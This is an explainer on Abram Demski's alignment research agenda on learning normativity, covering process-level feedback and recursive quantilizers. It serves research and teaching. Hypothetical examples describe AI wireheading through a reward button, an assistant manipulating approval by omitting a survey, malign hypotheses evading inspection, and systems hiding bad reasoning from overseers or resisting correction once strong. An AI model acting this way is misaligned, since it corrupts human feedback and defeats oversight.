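# Process-Level Feedback in Abram Demski's Learning Normativity Agenda

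## Why Demski wanted no fixed level of value specification

Process-level feedback is feedback on how an AI system reached an answer, rather than on the answer itself. Abram Demski, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made it one of three main requirements for a learning system in *Learning Normativity*, a research agenda in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want. The agenda appeared online in November 2020 and is now the first of ten posts in Demski's sequence *Pointing at Normativity*.

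Machine learning usually needs a loss function, a numerical score that training minimizes, and someone has to choose it. Alignment researchers call choosing the right training objective outer alignment. Inner alignment is the separate problem of ensuring that the trained system does not pursue some other objective. Demski started from the outer problem. Nobody can write down exactly what people value, and Demski argued that nobody can write down a perfect procedure for learning it either, or a perfect procedure for learning that procedure.

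### Correct usage without a rulebook

Demski uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, in the sense of what one "should" do. His main example is a child learning a language. The speech and writing the child learns from contain slips and typos, yet the child learns to tell mistakes from correct usage, so correct usage cannot simply be whatever people say most often. Nor is it a known set of rules. Native speakers cannot state the grammar of their own language, and linguists have struggled for years to do so. The rules taught in schools hold only in typical cases, and most children are fluent before they learn them. Human judgement is a better guide, though still fallible, because people recognise correct usage more reliably than they produce it and can often repair their own sentences.

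Common usage, rules and judgements all provide a great deal of information about correct language, but correct language could still differ from each of them. In statistical terms, there is no gold standard, meaning no measure good enough to stand in for the truth. Almost everyone learns to speak without one. A learner could even surpass its teachers. If it wrote with immaculate spelling and unusually clear argument, readers could recognise the result as better than human writing, even though all its examples came from humans.

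Demski used this picture to distinguish the agenda from two older ideas, imitation learning and value learning. Imitation learning copies what people do, including their mistakes. Value learning looks for a set of values that people are trying to maximise, whereas norms come from complicated negotiation between people and may not maximise anything.

One commenter wondered whether the difficulty arises only because language changes. If French stopped changing, its official authority, the Académie française, could perhaps write a nearly complete set of rules. Demski answered that the difficulty would remain. Even if English stopped changing, its speakers still could not infer the rules from statistics or state them all, and they would still have views on what good reasoning about the rules looks like. Those views are also something to learn, and people can be wrong about them too.

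### The regress

The most direct way to give a machine values is to write them down. Demski expected this to fail because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people want once someone optimises hard for the measure. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a program that learned to play the racing game CoastRunners. It never finished the course, because it had found a bug that gave it a high score for crashing round in circles.

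If the machine is instead left to learn what people value, its designers must still fix a learning rule, and a flawed rule invites wireheading, in which a system gains reward by controlling the reward signal instead of doing what the signal was meant to encourage. Demski traced this problem to the accuracy of the system's model of where its reward comes from. The model that best fits the data correctly identifies the source as the reward button, or whatever physical device delivers the reward. The model its designers want, in which reward is a sign of some underlying values, may predict the data less well. Manipulation of people arises in a similar way. If a system takes human values to be whatever human feedback indicates, then approval it has talked a person into still counts as that person's preference.

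A result that Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved about learning goals from behaviour applies even to a system that could do neither of these things. They model a person as an unknown reward function *R*, which scores actions in situations, and an unknown planner *p*, which contains all the person's biases and turns *R* into the observable behaviour π = *p*(*R*). A commuter who keeps missing the 8.15 may want to catch it and plan badly, or may want to miss it and plan well. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even an observer who knows π perfectly in every situation cannot rule out any *R*, because some planner produces π whatever reward function it receives. Whatever the AI then does on the person's behalf, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

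This result holds even if the learner prefers simple explanations, a preference that usually gets around no-free-lunch theorems. Given a description of the behaviour, absurd explanations add almost no length. The person might want nothing at all and merely act this way, be perfectly rational and want exactly what they do at each moment, or be perfectly anti-rational and want the reverse of everything they do. A sensible account, with recognisable goals and a catalogue of human biases, takes longer to state. It also has a counterpart of about the same length, in which the planner and the reward function both change sign, so the behaviour stays the same but every value is reversed. The length of a description depends on the programming language used, so Armstrong and Mindermann present this part as semi-formal, valid for any "reasonable" language. Asking people what they want doesn't solve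 the problem, because their answers are also behaviour, and the learner needs some assumption about how answers relate to wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions" about people that no amount of observation can supply. People often agree on who is being irrational, so they presumably share such assumptions, and a designer could try to give them to the machine as prior information. That amounts to learning how to learn human values, and Demski asked where the prior would come from. The machine could learn it from people, and Demski guessed that imitating human judgement would go 99% of the way, though he left open whether that is safe enough. But people do not endorse all of their own reactions, and learning the prior requires its own loss function, so the designers face a specification problem again, one level up.

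Assistance games are an attempt to build in this humility from the start. In these games, an AI works for a human whose goals it treats as unknown. The designers still fix a prior over possible goals and a model of how behaviour reveals those goals, so the regress applies to assistance games too.

Demski calls each step in the series a level: learning what to do, learning what is valued, learning how to learn what is valued, and so on. Each step up helps, because people can supply a rough loss function and useful feedback at the new level, but it also leaves something fixed that nobody fully trusts. Demski therefore proposed asking what would let a system learn at every level, instead of looking for the right level to fix.

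### What the learner must be able to do

The agenda sets out three main criteria, each with two further ones beneath it.

- No perfect feedback. The system must allow for the chance that any single piece of data is wrong. People should be able to give feedback with a stated degree of doubt (uncertain feedback), and the system should be able to revise its view of what feedback means (reinterpretable feedback).
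- No perfect loss function. At no level does anyone expect to supply a function that they would be happy for a machine to optimise outright. The system should keep every level open to correction (learning at all levels) and carry lessons from one level to others (between-level sharing).
- Process-level feedback. People should be able to correct how the system arrives at answers. Their corrections must reach every part of the system that adapts, including the part that handles feedback (whole-process feedback), and the system must generalise from them to kinds of reasoning (learned generalisation).

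The criteria in brackets are additional wishes. For instance, a system could largely cope with imperfect feedback without letting people express doubt. Uncertain feedback is the easiest of these criteria to meet, since probability theory already has tools for it. In a Jeffrey update, the trainer sets the probabilities that the learner should end up with, such as 90% that a picture shows a cat and 9% that it shows a dog. With virtual evidence, the trainer states only how strongly the label counts for "cat", and the learner combines that with what it already believes. Later evidence can overturn the label in either case, but neither tool lets the system discover that the label meant something else, so reinterpretable feedback is a separate and harder requirement.

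There are infinitely many levels, and people can comment on only a few. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021), Demski argues that the system must still learn at the others, because a system that is very unsure how it ought to learn cannot draw firm conclusions from anything it observes. Failing to learn at higher levels would therefore undermine learning at lower ones. The task would be hopeless with a separate learner for each level, but it might be feasible with a single learner that applies what it learns at one level to the rest. For example, Occam's razor is useful for choosing among theories of the world, theories of what people value and theories of how to find out what they value. The learner could also use the same signs at every level to recognise a malign hypothesis, which is a candidate model that fits the data but pursues aims its trainers would reject.

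The learner does not need to sort its thoughts into levels for this to work. Advice on how to handle uncertainty about values is roughly third-level, above facts about the task and facts about the values themselves. Demski asks only that the system be able to take such advice when someone offers it.

### Does anyone need all of this?

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who reviewed the agenda for a newsletter, thought its criteria were stronger than necessary. Shah and Demski debated this in the comments on Demski's follow-up post, *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020). Shah argued that a fixed method of interpreting feedback can be wrong in places and still lead to good outcomes. Once a system has a passable notion of being helpful, or of being corrigible (willing to accept correction), "we're probably fine". Shah also doubted that people could do their part, because when they think about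 method they often miss considerations that would be obvious in a concrete case.

Demski answered the second point by saying that the system must be able to accept feedback at any level, but people need not provide it at every level. Shah asked whether Demski would settle for a system with five levels if people could give no useful feedback at level six or above. Demski said that it would depend, and that some versions of this discovery would be a strong reason to reconsider. In the version Demski discussed, people fail at level six only because they cannot hold so many levels in working memory. The system should then reason as if it had received the feedback that people with better memories would have given, to the extent that people consider such reasoners better. Lower levels also provide evidence about higher ones. When people habitually reason in a certain way, they probably approve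 of it, though the system must learn to be cautious here because people have habits of thought they would disown. This account of what the system should do is reasonable, but it relies heavily on generalisation. Demski acknowledged the danger that a system generalising naively from people would reproduce their ineptitude at high levels along with their good sense.

On the first point, both of them used Boltzmann rationality as the test case. In this standard model of how behaviour reveals goals, people choose an action *a* with a probability proportional to exp(*V*(*a*)), where *V*(*a*) is the action's value to them. An action worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. Because people in the model sometimes choose worse actions, a single choice is only weak evidence of their goals, and Shah suspected that the model succeeds because it allows for this uncertainty.

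Demski drew the opposite lesson. Under the model, the most valuable action is always the most probable one. Psychologists have collected many problems that most people get wrong, and a learner using the model must conclude that people want the wrong answers to them. More data would make it more confident in that conclusion. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the same weakness, noting that human errors are systematic and that repeated errors distort the inference. Demski granted that the model works well for current systems but expected it to lead much more capable ones to dramatically wrong conclusions about human values.

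One of Shah's two replies was that a training scheme differs from the system it produces. Developers can train a language model on human comparisons, using the Boltzmann assumption to turn them into a score, and the model may still learn to interpret instructions far more sensibly than the assumption alone would allow, at every level at once. This is a serious argument against the need for special machinery, but the score still depends on the crude assumption. Where people reliably prefer a worse answer, training favours that answer, however well the model understands them.

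Shah also rejected the demand for a method that works at any level of capability. Shah agreed that a fixed interpretation would break in an arbitrarily powerful system, but argued that it could keep working in systems well beyond human ability, which could then help design their successors. Developers would notice when a method stopped working and repair it. They might, for example, confine a system to a list of approved situations, have it fall back on a safe default everywhere else, and lengthen the list over time. Shah acknowledged that this plan works only if people can still fix the failure, which rules out a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to resist.

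Demski thought that condition harder to meet than Shah did, because developers may misjudge how capable a system is and so choose the wrong tools for it. GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, could imitate a great variety of people, which Demski took as a sign that it was smarter than its ordinary output suggested. Shah expected good techniques to keep working through increases of many orders of magnitude in computing power and data, which would leave a wide margin for misjudgement. Neither had an experiment to settle the question. Demski conceded that if step-by-step repair works, the scheme would be one useful tool among several, and he described the criteria as a goalpost that is necessary only as long as nobody finds a true solution at some finite level. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether people will notice a misreading of human feedback while they can still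 correct it.

Jérémy raised the question of need again in a June 2021 review, written with the approval of Adam Shimi and Joe Collman as part of an attempt to bring peer review to alignment posts. The first of the review's two main criticisms was that language has no single correct usage. Ideals differ between genres, as with the standards of factual accuracy in journalism and fiction, and people who lay down rules for a whole language usually have a social or political aim. On this view, a superhuman writer would beat people at many tasks, each with its own norms, rather than come closer to a single ideal. This criticism weakens Demski's example more than his conclusion, because a learner can still face unreliable data, rules and judges within each genre. Jérémy accepted Demski's worries about uncertain feedback as valid.

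The second criticism was that Demski had shown that the criteria are useful but had not shown that they are critical for safety, so a reader could dismiss them as nice to have. The reviewers noted that Demski had since supplied the missing arguments in a later post. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, from March 2021, fits that description, and Demski began it by admitting dissatisfaction with the earlier explanation. One of its arguments is that people who choose a loss function mean it as a rough guide to what is good, but the machine is given it as an exact definition. Learning at all levels would let people correct this mistake wherever they had made it. That is a good reason to want the criteria, but it doesn't prove that a system without them would be dangerous. Demski came closest to claiming that a criterion is necessary in the case of process-level feedback, which the post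 calls "obviously critical" for inner alignment because people need some way to tell a system which kinds of hypotheses to avoid.

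## Feedback on how an AI reasons

Process-level feedback lets people object to how a system reached an answer even when they can find nothing wrong with the answer. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, so a teacher who marks only answers will give full credit. The teacher could wait until the pupil tries the same trick on 13/34 and wrongly gets 1/4 again, or could say straight away that digits do not cancel. Demski describes this kind of correction in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* as telling a system that a pattern of thinking is good or bad, without having to restate the judgement in terms of consequences.

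The pupil's trick produces wrong answers, so someone would eventually notice it. By contrast, Demski argues in *Learning Normativity* that feedback on outputs alone cannot eliminate wireheading or manipulation.

### Faults that marking answers cannot remove

Suppose a robot tidies rooms and a trainer presses a reward button when a room is tidy. The robot can see the button. Over 1,000 trials the trainer makes ten mistakes, rewarding an untidy room or failing to reward a tidy one. A model in which reward comes from the button predicts all 1,000 results with certainty. A model in which reward comes from tidiness, with a 1% allowance for slips, gives those results a probability of 0.99⁹⁹⁰ × 0.01¹⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁵. The results are therefore roughly 2 × 10²⁴ times more probable under the button model. Even if the trainer had made no mistakes, a tidiness model could at best have matched the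 button model, and only by making no allowance for slips.

More feedback of the same kind does not help, because all of it arrives through the button. Even if the trainer withholds reward whenever the robot reaches for the button, the button model still fits the feedback. It predicts no reward for reaching in front of the trainer and plenty of reward for reaching when nobody can interfere.

With process-level feedback, the trainer could penalise the button model for how it explains reward and favour a model that attributes reward to something people value. Demski presents this as a way to overcome the learner's incentive to model its reward accurately.

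Demski had no citation when a commenter asked for one, and gave the argument about the button instead. It concerns model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a model of its surroundings and uses that model to plan for reward. The argument is persuasive for a system that can work out where its reward comes from. A weaker system might never factor the button into its plans, and feedback on results alone could then be enough for a long time.

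Manipulation raises the same problem. Suppose an assistant leaves an unwelcome survey out of a planning report, and its trainer approves the report. If the assistant's model equates people's values with whatever their feedback indicates, the omission counts as a success. If the trainer later finds the survey and complains, the complaint counts as correct too, and the assistant can learn that omissions are bad when someone discovers them. No verdict on a report can count against this model, because the model defines every verdict as correct. People would have to give feedback on the model itself, favouring models in which human approval can be corrupted, including by the assistant's own persuasion.

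Demski suggests that process-level feedback could also help with corrigibility, since people can often tell that something is wrong even when they can't write down a function that represents what they want. He calls it a good tool for training and "perhaps a necessary one".

### Why deleting a hypothesis teaches so little

Demski used Bayesian learning to work out what a learner would have to do with such feedback. A Bayesian learner holds a set of hypotheses with weights that add up to 1. When data arrive, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to those data, then rescales the weights to add up to 1 again. Process-level feedback here is feedback about the hypotheses. If a trainer judges one to be malign, probability theory allows the learner to set its weight to zero, just as it would if the data had contradicted it.

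But the learner doesn't generalise from the deletion. Demski's example is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction whose hypotheses are computer programs, with more initial weight on shorter ones. Programs that begin with the same stretch of code, called a prefix, may have a lot in common, because a prefix can set up a new programming language for the rest of the program. Ideally, rejecting a program would cast doubt on others with the same prefix.

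An invented example shows that it does the reverse. Hypotheses a1 and a2 share a prefix and have a weight of 0.2 each, and all the other hypotheses together have 0.6. The trainer finds that a1 is malign and deletes it, which leaves a total weight of 0.8. Rescaling then raises the others to 0.75 and a2 to 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the learner gives a2 more weight than before, even though its closest relative was just found to be malign. The prefix's total weight drops from 0.4 to 0.25, but only because a1 is gone.

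A trainer who works like this has to find every malign hypothesis individually. This is impossible even in principle in Solomonoff induction, because any program has infinitely many variants that differ only trivially.

### A second level that nobody can correct

The learner could do better if it also had hypotheses about hypotheses. Demski next considers a two-level design in which first-level hypotheses predict data and second-level hypotheses predict which first-level hypotheses are malign. People label some first-level hypotheses, and the second level generalises from those labels.

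Suppose that the second level gives the prefix shared by a1 and a2 a 0.5 chance of being malign. If it is malign, each program that begins with it has a 0.9 chance of being bad, and if it is not, the chance is 0.1. Before any feedback, the chance that a2 is bad is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

Now the trainer labels a1 bad. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the prefix is malign becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9,

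and the chance that a2 is bad becomes

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

A single label greatly raised the learner's estimate that a program the trainer never looked at is unsound. If the trainer had cleared a1 instead, the same calculation would have lowered that estimate for a2 to 0.18. The learner can use these estimates to adjust its weights. Under the actual label, a2 has a 0.18 chance of being sound. If the learner knows that all the other hypotheses are sound and multiplies a2's weight by this chance, a2's weight after rescaling is about 0.06, compared with 0.25 when the trainer only deleted a1.

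All of this depends on the second level being right about prefixes, and people cannot correct it if it is wrong. Under a rival second-level hypothesis, Q, a1 had a 0.5 chance of being bad for reasons specific to a1, and a2 is almost certainly fine. The label on a1 fits Q as well as it fits the prefix theory, so it favors neither. Labelling a2 would help decide between them, but people can label only the programs they understand, and Q could match every label they can give while being wrong about the rest. Even a trainer who saw from Q's code that it exists to get a2 past inspection could not report this, because the design accepts feedback only about the first level.

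Demski points out that, without some reason to think otherwise, we should expect second-level hypotheses to be malign as often as first-level ones. A third level added to oversee the second would have the same problem, so the regress of levels would continue.

Because of these failures, Demski adds two further demands to process-level feedback. Deletion changes one hypothesis at a time, so he asks for learned generalisation. The two-level learner generalises, but feedback cannot reach part of it, so he also asks for whole-process feedback. *Four Motivations* describes this as judging a thought by its "entire chain of origination", including whatever led the system to trust it.

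Either demand is easy to meet alone. Trainers could delete hypotheses by hand anywhere in a system, and a separate judging level can generalise from labels. To meet both demands, Demski suggests treating the feedback at one level as data for the next and combining this with sharing between levels. This approach ultimately leads to a single level that can accept feedback about itself.

### Hypotheses that judge themselves

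In such a learner, a hypothesis must both predict data and specify how to evaluate hypotheses, including its rivals and itself. How much the learner endorses a hypothesis can then depend on how much it already endorses that hypothesis.

Consistency alone doesn't determine what a learner should believe. Suppose a toy learner has two hypotheses and sets the weight of each to the share of approval it receives, where an approval counts in proportion to the weight of the hypothesis that gives it. If each hypothesis approves fully of itself and not at all of the other, every split of the weights satisfies this rule, including 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.9 and 0.1.

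New evidence causes a different problem. Suppose hypotheses H and K assigned the same probability to today's observation, and a third hypothesis, J, assigned it a higher one. Under Bayes' rule, J gains weight and the ratio between H and K stays the same, because it changes only when one of them predicts better than the other. But if J also implies that K is malign, J's success should lower K's weight relative to H's. Demski thought such updates seem bound to violate Bayes' rule, and found it "quite unclear" how they should work. The two-level learner obeys the rule only because a fixed probability distribution covers both of its levels, including the prefix probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. Whole-process feedback would open that distribution to correction too.

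A commenter on *Four Motivations* doubted that the problem was so difficult, guessing that a couple of people working part-time could solve it in a few years. The commenter sketched a system that keeps a log of its thoughts and has a component that reads the log, judges what it finds and modifies the system accordingly. The component would occasionally modify itself too. It might use too much computing power, or accidentally remove its own ability to make good edits, but the commenter thought neither problem looked insurmountable.

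Demski agreed that whole-process feedback might not even be a multi-year obstacle. He had called it technically challenging mainly to make clear that adding another level, which he expected some readers to think of, does not solve it. He thought the difficulty lay in the recursion and in meeting this demand together with all the others, since each demand may have an easy solution but the solutions may not combine. He did not say what was wrong with the log itself. The sketch gives every part of the system a way to be changed, which is much of what whole-process feedback requires. But it leaves out a rule for how the component should judge its own entries, so a malign component can read a record of its own reasoning and approve it.

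Demski also wanted a guarantee that such a learner would work, like the regret bound for Bayesian prediction, which limits how much worse the learner can do than its best hypothesis. If a learner starts with a weight of *w* on some hypothesis, its total log loss will never exceed that hypothesis's by more than log₂(1/*w*) bits, however many predictions it makes. For a weight of 0.2, the limit is about 2.3 bits. Solomonoff induction has no such bound for updates about hypotheses, because it only predicts sense data. A person can tell the learner that a program is malign, but there is no limit on how many more mistakes it will make about which programs are malign. Demski called this "a pretty big hole in Bayesian learning theory".

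Demski thought theorists could fill this gap because logical induction had grown out of the discovery of one very broad regret bound that implied many other desirable properties. Logical induction also does without three assumptions of Solomonoff induction: unlimited computing power, observations that come in sequence, and a true hypothesis somewhere in the set of hypotheses. Demski hoped for similar bounds on as many types of feedback as possible. He told a commenter that the resulting theory need not be Bayesian, and that finding out it could not be Bayesian would be interesting.

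That commenter had proposed a more practical route, called relaxed adversarial training. A person oversees a model with help from an earlier version of it. Developers then train the model on the overseer's verdicts and also train it to imitate the overseer, so the model also learns to judge. Demski accepted that this could achieve a version of what he wanted. Developers could already apply penalties to neural networks, and he did not dispute that these might work. But he saw no theory of when and how far a correction will generalise that was as rigorous as the theories for other kinds of learning.

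### What it would mean for inner alignment

Inner alignment is a separate problem because training normally scores only what a system produces. Two systems can give the same outputs during training, and so get the same score, even if one pursues a different aim. A system that accepts feedback on its whole process exposes all its internal workings to training. In Demski's terms, its insides become "outer", and if people could supply the right feedback, no inner alignment problem would remain. The two-level learner falls short because its second level is still internal and unscored.

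Demski presented this as a preliminary step in one possible approach to inner alignment, not as a solution. The approach is for people who want a system to learn inner alignment instead of having it settled in advance, who think of the task as giving feedback on hypotheses, and who do not trust a separate level to receive that feedback. He argued that they need to specify what learning means in this setting. He was partly responding to Stuart Armstrong's view that Bayesian learners can overcome many safety problems if they have the right prior information. Demski was unsure whether Armstrong meant to include inner alignment. If he did, someone would first have to find a way to give the learner that information, and ruling out hypotheses one by one is too weak a method for doing so.

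Demski conceded that even a working theory would face three obstacles, one of which is transparency. People cannot read most of the models that a powerful learner would consider, so they cannot say which ones reason badly. They would need strong transparency tools, and the system would still have to generalise from the simple cases they can label to cases they cannot understand, which becomes very hard if they can label only extremely simple ones. A commenter had assumed that transparency was the whole difficulty, since a learned system mixes thoughts about the world with thoughts about its own thoughts. Demski replied that the problem would remain even with "magical transparency tools", and that he was trying to design the system in which one would want to use them.

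The system must also start out benign. It interprets each correction itself, so a malign system could take "avoid reasoning like this" to mean "avoid reasoning like this where people can see it". Demski hoped for a basin of attraction, a range of starting points from which good generalisations lead to better ones. The early generalisations could be simplistic as long as people could trust them.

Another commenter on *Four Motivations* argued that small flaws at the start might not matter. A theory that assesses itself has to end up rating itself well, and far fewer theories can do this than could serve as starting points. These end points are probably separate from one another, so if the process leading to them is continuous, a slight change at the start cannot move the result from one to another. That would make a basin tolerant of minor errors. But continuity is an assumption, and a malign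 system can also rate itself highly, so the argument doesn't show how to find a good starting point.

The remaining obstacle is that a straightforward version of the learner has to run its hypotheses, which are programs, in order to evaluate them. Feedback may reduce a malign program's weight to one in a billion. That limits the program's influence on the learner's predictions, but the program could still exploit a flaw in the computer if the learner runs it.

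## Two attempts to build a learner that can reinterpret its feedback

Demski feared that his criteria might look impossible to meet, so he sketched two formal models of a learner, one in November 2020 and a revised one that December. He thought the November model failed most clearly on reinterpretable feedback, the requirement that a system can revise its view of what feedback means.

### Doubting a label and misreading it

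Jeffrey updates and virtual evidence let a trainer express doubt about a label, but the trainer has to decide how much doubt when giving the label. Suppose a trainer marks an answer "bad" and declares that the mark is 4 to 1 evidence that the answer is bad. A learner that started at even odds now assigns an 80% probability to the answer being bad. Later evidence about the answer can lower that probability, but it can't change the 4 to 1 weight of the mark.

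*Learning Normativity* describes a trainer whose feedback is less reliable just before lunch. A learner that discovers this should give less weight to every past late-morning mark. If the marks deserve odds of only 3 to 2, confidence in the answer above drops to 60%.

Sometimes the learner judges the strength of feedback correctly but misunderstands its content. People who call something "weird" often mean that it is unusual, but sometimes they mean that it is bad. People who say they don't understand a proposal often mean that they don't endorse it. Demski wanted the learner to attach a set of possible interpretations to each piece of feedback and learn which one the person had in mind. The learner should also keep what it learned from old labels when its concepts change, for example if it stops distinguishing fruit from vegetables. But a learner that works out for itself what feedback means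 seems to have no fixed loss function to train on.

### Feedback as a message

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had worked on the same problem. He suggested a different starting point in the comments, then wrote it up as *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* (2020). A communication prior is the assumption that someone chose their words to tell you something.

In Wentworth's example, Alice has a red triangle, a blue square or a red circle, and wants Bob to know which. She can send one of three messages: "My object is round", "My object is red" or "This is not a pipe". Taken literally, "round" means the circle, "red" leaves the circle and the triangle at 1/2 each, and "not a pipe" leaves all three objects at 1/3. But Bob also knows that Alice picked the message that would make him most confident of the right object. She would have said "round" if she had the circle, so "red"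 must mean the triangle. Since she would have said "round" for the circle and "red" for the triangle, "not a pipe" must mean the square. Repeating this reasoning doesn't change Bob's interpretations.

Real people do not choose their words so carefully, so an AI would need to replace the ideal Alice with a rough model of how people choose them. It could also treat its own source code as a message from its programmers, and recognise a bug as something they had not meant. Wentworth hoped for a basin of convergence, in which the AI would correct its code and its model of people as long as both started close enough. But he thought the idea solved "basically none of the core problems of alignment", since designers would still have to supply a reasonably accurate model of people and some way of directing the AI towards what people value.

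Demski agreed that a system has to see human communication as an attempt to communicate, and admitted that his November model did not do this. But he objected that starting there hard-codes one particular model of communication, which the system can then never move beyond. He preferred to work out first how a system could learn at all levels, and then to teach it about communication as part of its wider education. Treating the source code as a message might make this model less rigid, but he thought that would be very difficult. Wentworth largely accepted the criticism, and added that there was essentially no theory showing that an AI could move beyond its initial model.

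A commenter on Wentworth's post mentioned research in which assuming that a speaker is literal was more robust than assuming that the speaker teaches skilfully, presumably because the literal assumption does not rule out meanings that real people sometimes intend. This gives some support to Demski's December model, in which the learner begins with literal readings and refines them later.

### Quantilizers

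Demski built both models out of quantilizers, a kind of mild optimiser that Jessica Taylor devised at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *New paper* (2015), MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, contrasts them with systems that maximise a score and so exploit whatever the score leaves out. A quantilizer has a value function, which scores options, and a safe distribution, in which catastrophic options are rare. The safe distribution might consist of actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. The quantilizer ranks the options in this distribution by score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, a setting that controls how hard it optimises.

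If there are 1,000 equally likely plans and *q* is 0.1, the quantilizer picks at random from the 100 plans with the highest scores. Each of those plans goes from a 1 in 1,000 chance to a 1 in 100 chance, so no plan becomes more than ten times as likely as before. Whatever hidden harm the plans might do, the expected harm is therefore at most ten times what it would be if the system drew a plan from the safe distribution.

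*When to use quantilization* works out the conditions for this guarantee. If actions can be much worse than their scores suggest but not much better, no strategy has a better guarantee than quantilization. If they can also be much better, hidden gains and losses may cancel out across the safe distribution while the top fraction contains only the losses. In that case, the only strategy with any guarantee is to imitate the safe distribution exactly.

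More recent theory supports optimising gently near a trusted baseline. According to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy for what people want will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about their wishes. But an agent under a soft constraint to stay near the baseline can improve on it with even a modest amount of information. This result does not show how to build a quantilizer, however. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, an author of a related proposal for risk-averse AIs said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

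### The November model

A designer who sets the value function, the safe distribution or *q* in advance may lock in a mistake. Demski proposed that the system learn all three, using further quantilizers to choose them and still more quantilizers to choose the inputs to those quantilizers.

To make this manageable, he defined a single type of object with four parts: an output (such as a plan or a piece of text), a value function, a safe distribution and an optimisation setting. In practice the object would be a program or neural network that can produce all four. Each selection step quantilizes using the value function of one object, the safe distribution of a second and the optimisation setting of a third. The result is a new object of the same type.

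These steps form a tree, so ten rounds of selection require 3¹⁰ = 59,049 starting objects. Demski was looking for a stationary distribution, meaning that if three objects drawn from it go into a selection step, the object that comes out follows the same distribution. Adding more levels then makes no difference, so a single distribution can stand in for infinitely many levels. A user draws an object from it and reads off the output.

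Many distributions are stationary, including plenty of crazy ones. Demski identified each by the starting distribution that leads to it. The learner has to hold beliefs about whole starting distributions because the result depends on the mixture. He compared this to flipping a biased coin twice and recording a 1 if the two results differ. A coin that always lands heads or always lands tails never gives a 1, but a fair coin gives a 1 half the time.

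The learner turns feedback at any level into an update on the objects. If people reject an object, the learner lowers the probability of every starting distribution that tends to produce it. Suppose two starting distributions, A and B, are equally probable, and A's tree produces a flawed object 40% of the time while B's produces it 10% of the time. Demski does not give an exact rule, but a simple one would weight each distribution by its chance of not producing the object, which is 0.6 for A and 0.9 for B. A's probability then falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The rejection generalises because everything else that A favours also becomes less probable.

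People could use the same mechanism in several ways:

- Labelling an answer as wrong counts against every object that contains that answer.
- Evidence about what people value counts against objects whose value functions disagree with it.
- Records of human behaviour count against objects whose safe distributions fit them badly.
- Advice on how to judge safe distributions counts against objects whose value functions score other objects' safe distributions badly.
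- Value functions can examine the source code of other objects, so people can teach them to give very low scores to suspicious code.

Even so, Demski thought the model had two serious faults. The worse one was that someone has to decide how to translate each piece of feedback into an update, and that translation is then fixed. The system might learn a better way to interpret evidence about values and apply it to other data, but it would still respond to new feedback in the old way, so a model meant to learn how to learn could do so only in a shallow sense.

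The other fault was that most of the starting objects might be malign. They could select successors that look innocent but contain subtle bugs that serve the same goals. By the time the distribution stops changing, the malign objects are gone, so an update against them has no effect. People could remove them from the starting distribution directly, but nothing above that distribution selected them, so the learner has no selection habits to correct and cannot generalise from the removal. Demski had found the same weakness in deleting hypotheses one at a time.

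The only solution he could see was to assume that the starting distribution is already stationary. Any malign object present at the start would then also appear in every later round, where feedback could apply to it and to whatever helped select it. But he knew of no way to find stationary distributions without running the selection process, which would mean running code that might be malign.

### The December model

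In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski replaced the four-part objects with question-answering systems. Such a system can answer ordinary questions, and it can also provide a value function or a safe distribution for selecting other question-answering systems. Demski had no better way to choose *q* and left it aside.

People supply the first safe distribution and value function, and the first round of quantilization produces a new distribution of systems. In the next round, one system drawn from that distribution supplies the value function and another supplies the safe distribution. The process repeats until further rounds make no difference. Each system is evaluated by one from an independent branch of the tree, which may detect different mistakes, so no system evaluates itself.

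The first value function interprets feedback literally. It might turn explicit marks into a score and ignore written comments. Its data would include ordinary questions and answers, systems that people have inspected and labelled "ok" or "bad", and individual reasoning steps that people have labelled bad. Later value functions come from the systems themselves, which should by then be better at using comments and context. They can, for example, go back to the late-morning marks and discount them.

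With this arrangement Demski hoped to reconcile robust listening with arbitrary reinterpretation. Robust listening means that the system never ends up entirely ignoring people. Arbitrary reinterpretation means that it can completely revise its view of what their feedback meant, using a rich model of what people mean. These demands conflict because a system free to reinterpret everything could explain away every complaint. In the December model, people who see a system do something stupid can add feedback against it, and the literal first round rules out systems that behave that way. They can also add feedback against systems that fail to penalise the behaviour in others, and against systems that tolerate that failure. Only systems that pass the literal round may interpret the feedback less literally in later rounds, so the final result depends completely on both the literal reading and the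 more careful one.

The reconciliation works only if systems that can look beyond the literal test are able to pass it. Demski also needed feedback at one level to affect the others, and Shah, who had reviewed the agenda, could not see how it would. Demski replied that one compact system has to be ready to answer questions at every level, so correcting a third-level judgement changes parts of the system that other levels also use. The correction is also an example of the fourth-level skill of judging third-level judgements, and the same pattern continues at higher levels.

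### How it differs from iterated amplification

The December model is close to iterated amplification, Paul Christiano's scheme for training AI systems beyond human ability. A person answers questions with help from copies of a model, developers train a faster model to reproduce the combined result, and the cycle repeats. The scheme aims to approximate HCH, an idealized huge tree of copies of one person, each answering questions by consulting further copies. Demski kept the cycle but replaced the assisted person with a quantilization step. After each step, developers would train an efficient approximation of the resulting distribution and draw the next pair of judges from it.

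In iterated amplification, a person makes the decisions at every stage. That may make it safer, but may also limit the system to what people can achieve by breaking problems into parts. In the December model, people provide the starting point and supervise, but the system is allowed to adopt any improvement in how it reasons, including corrections to how people reason.

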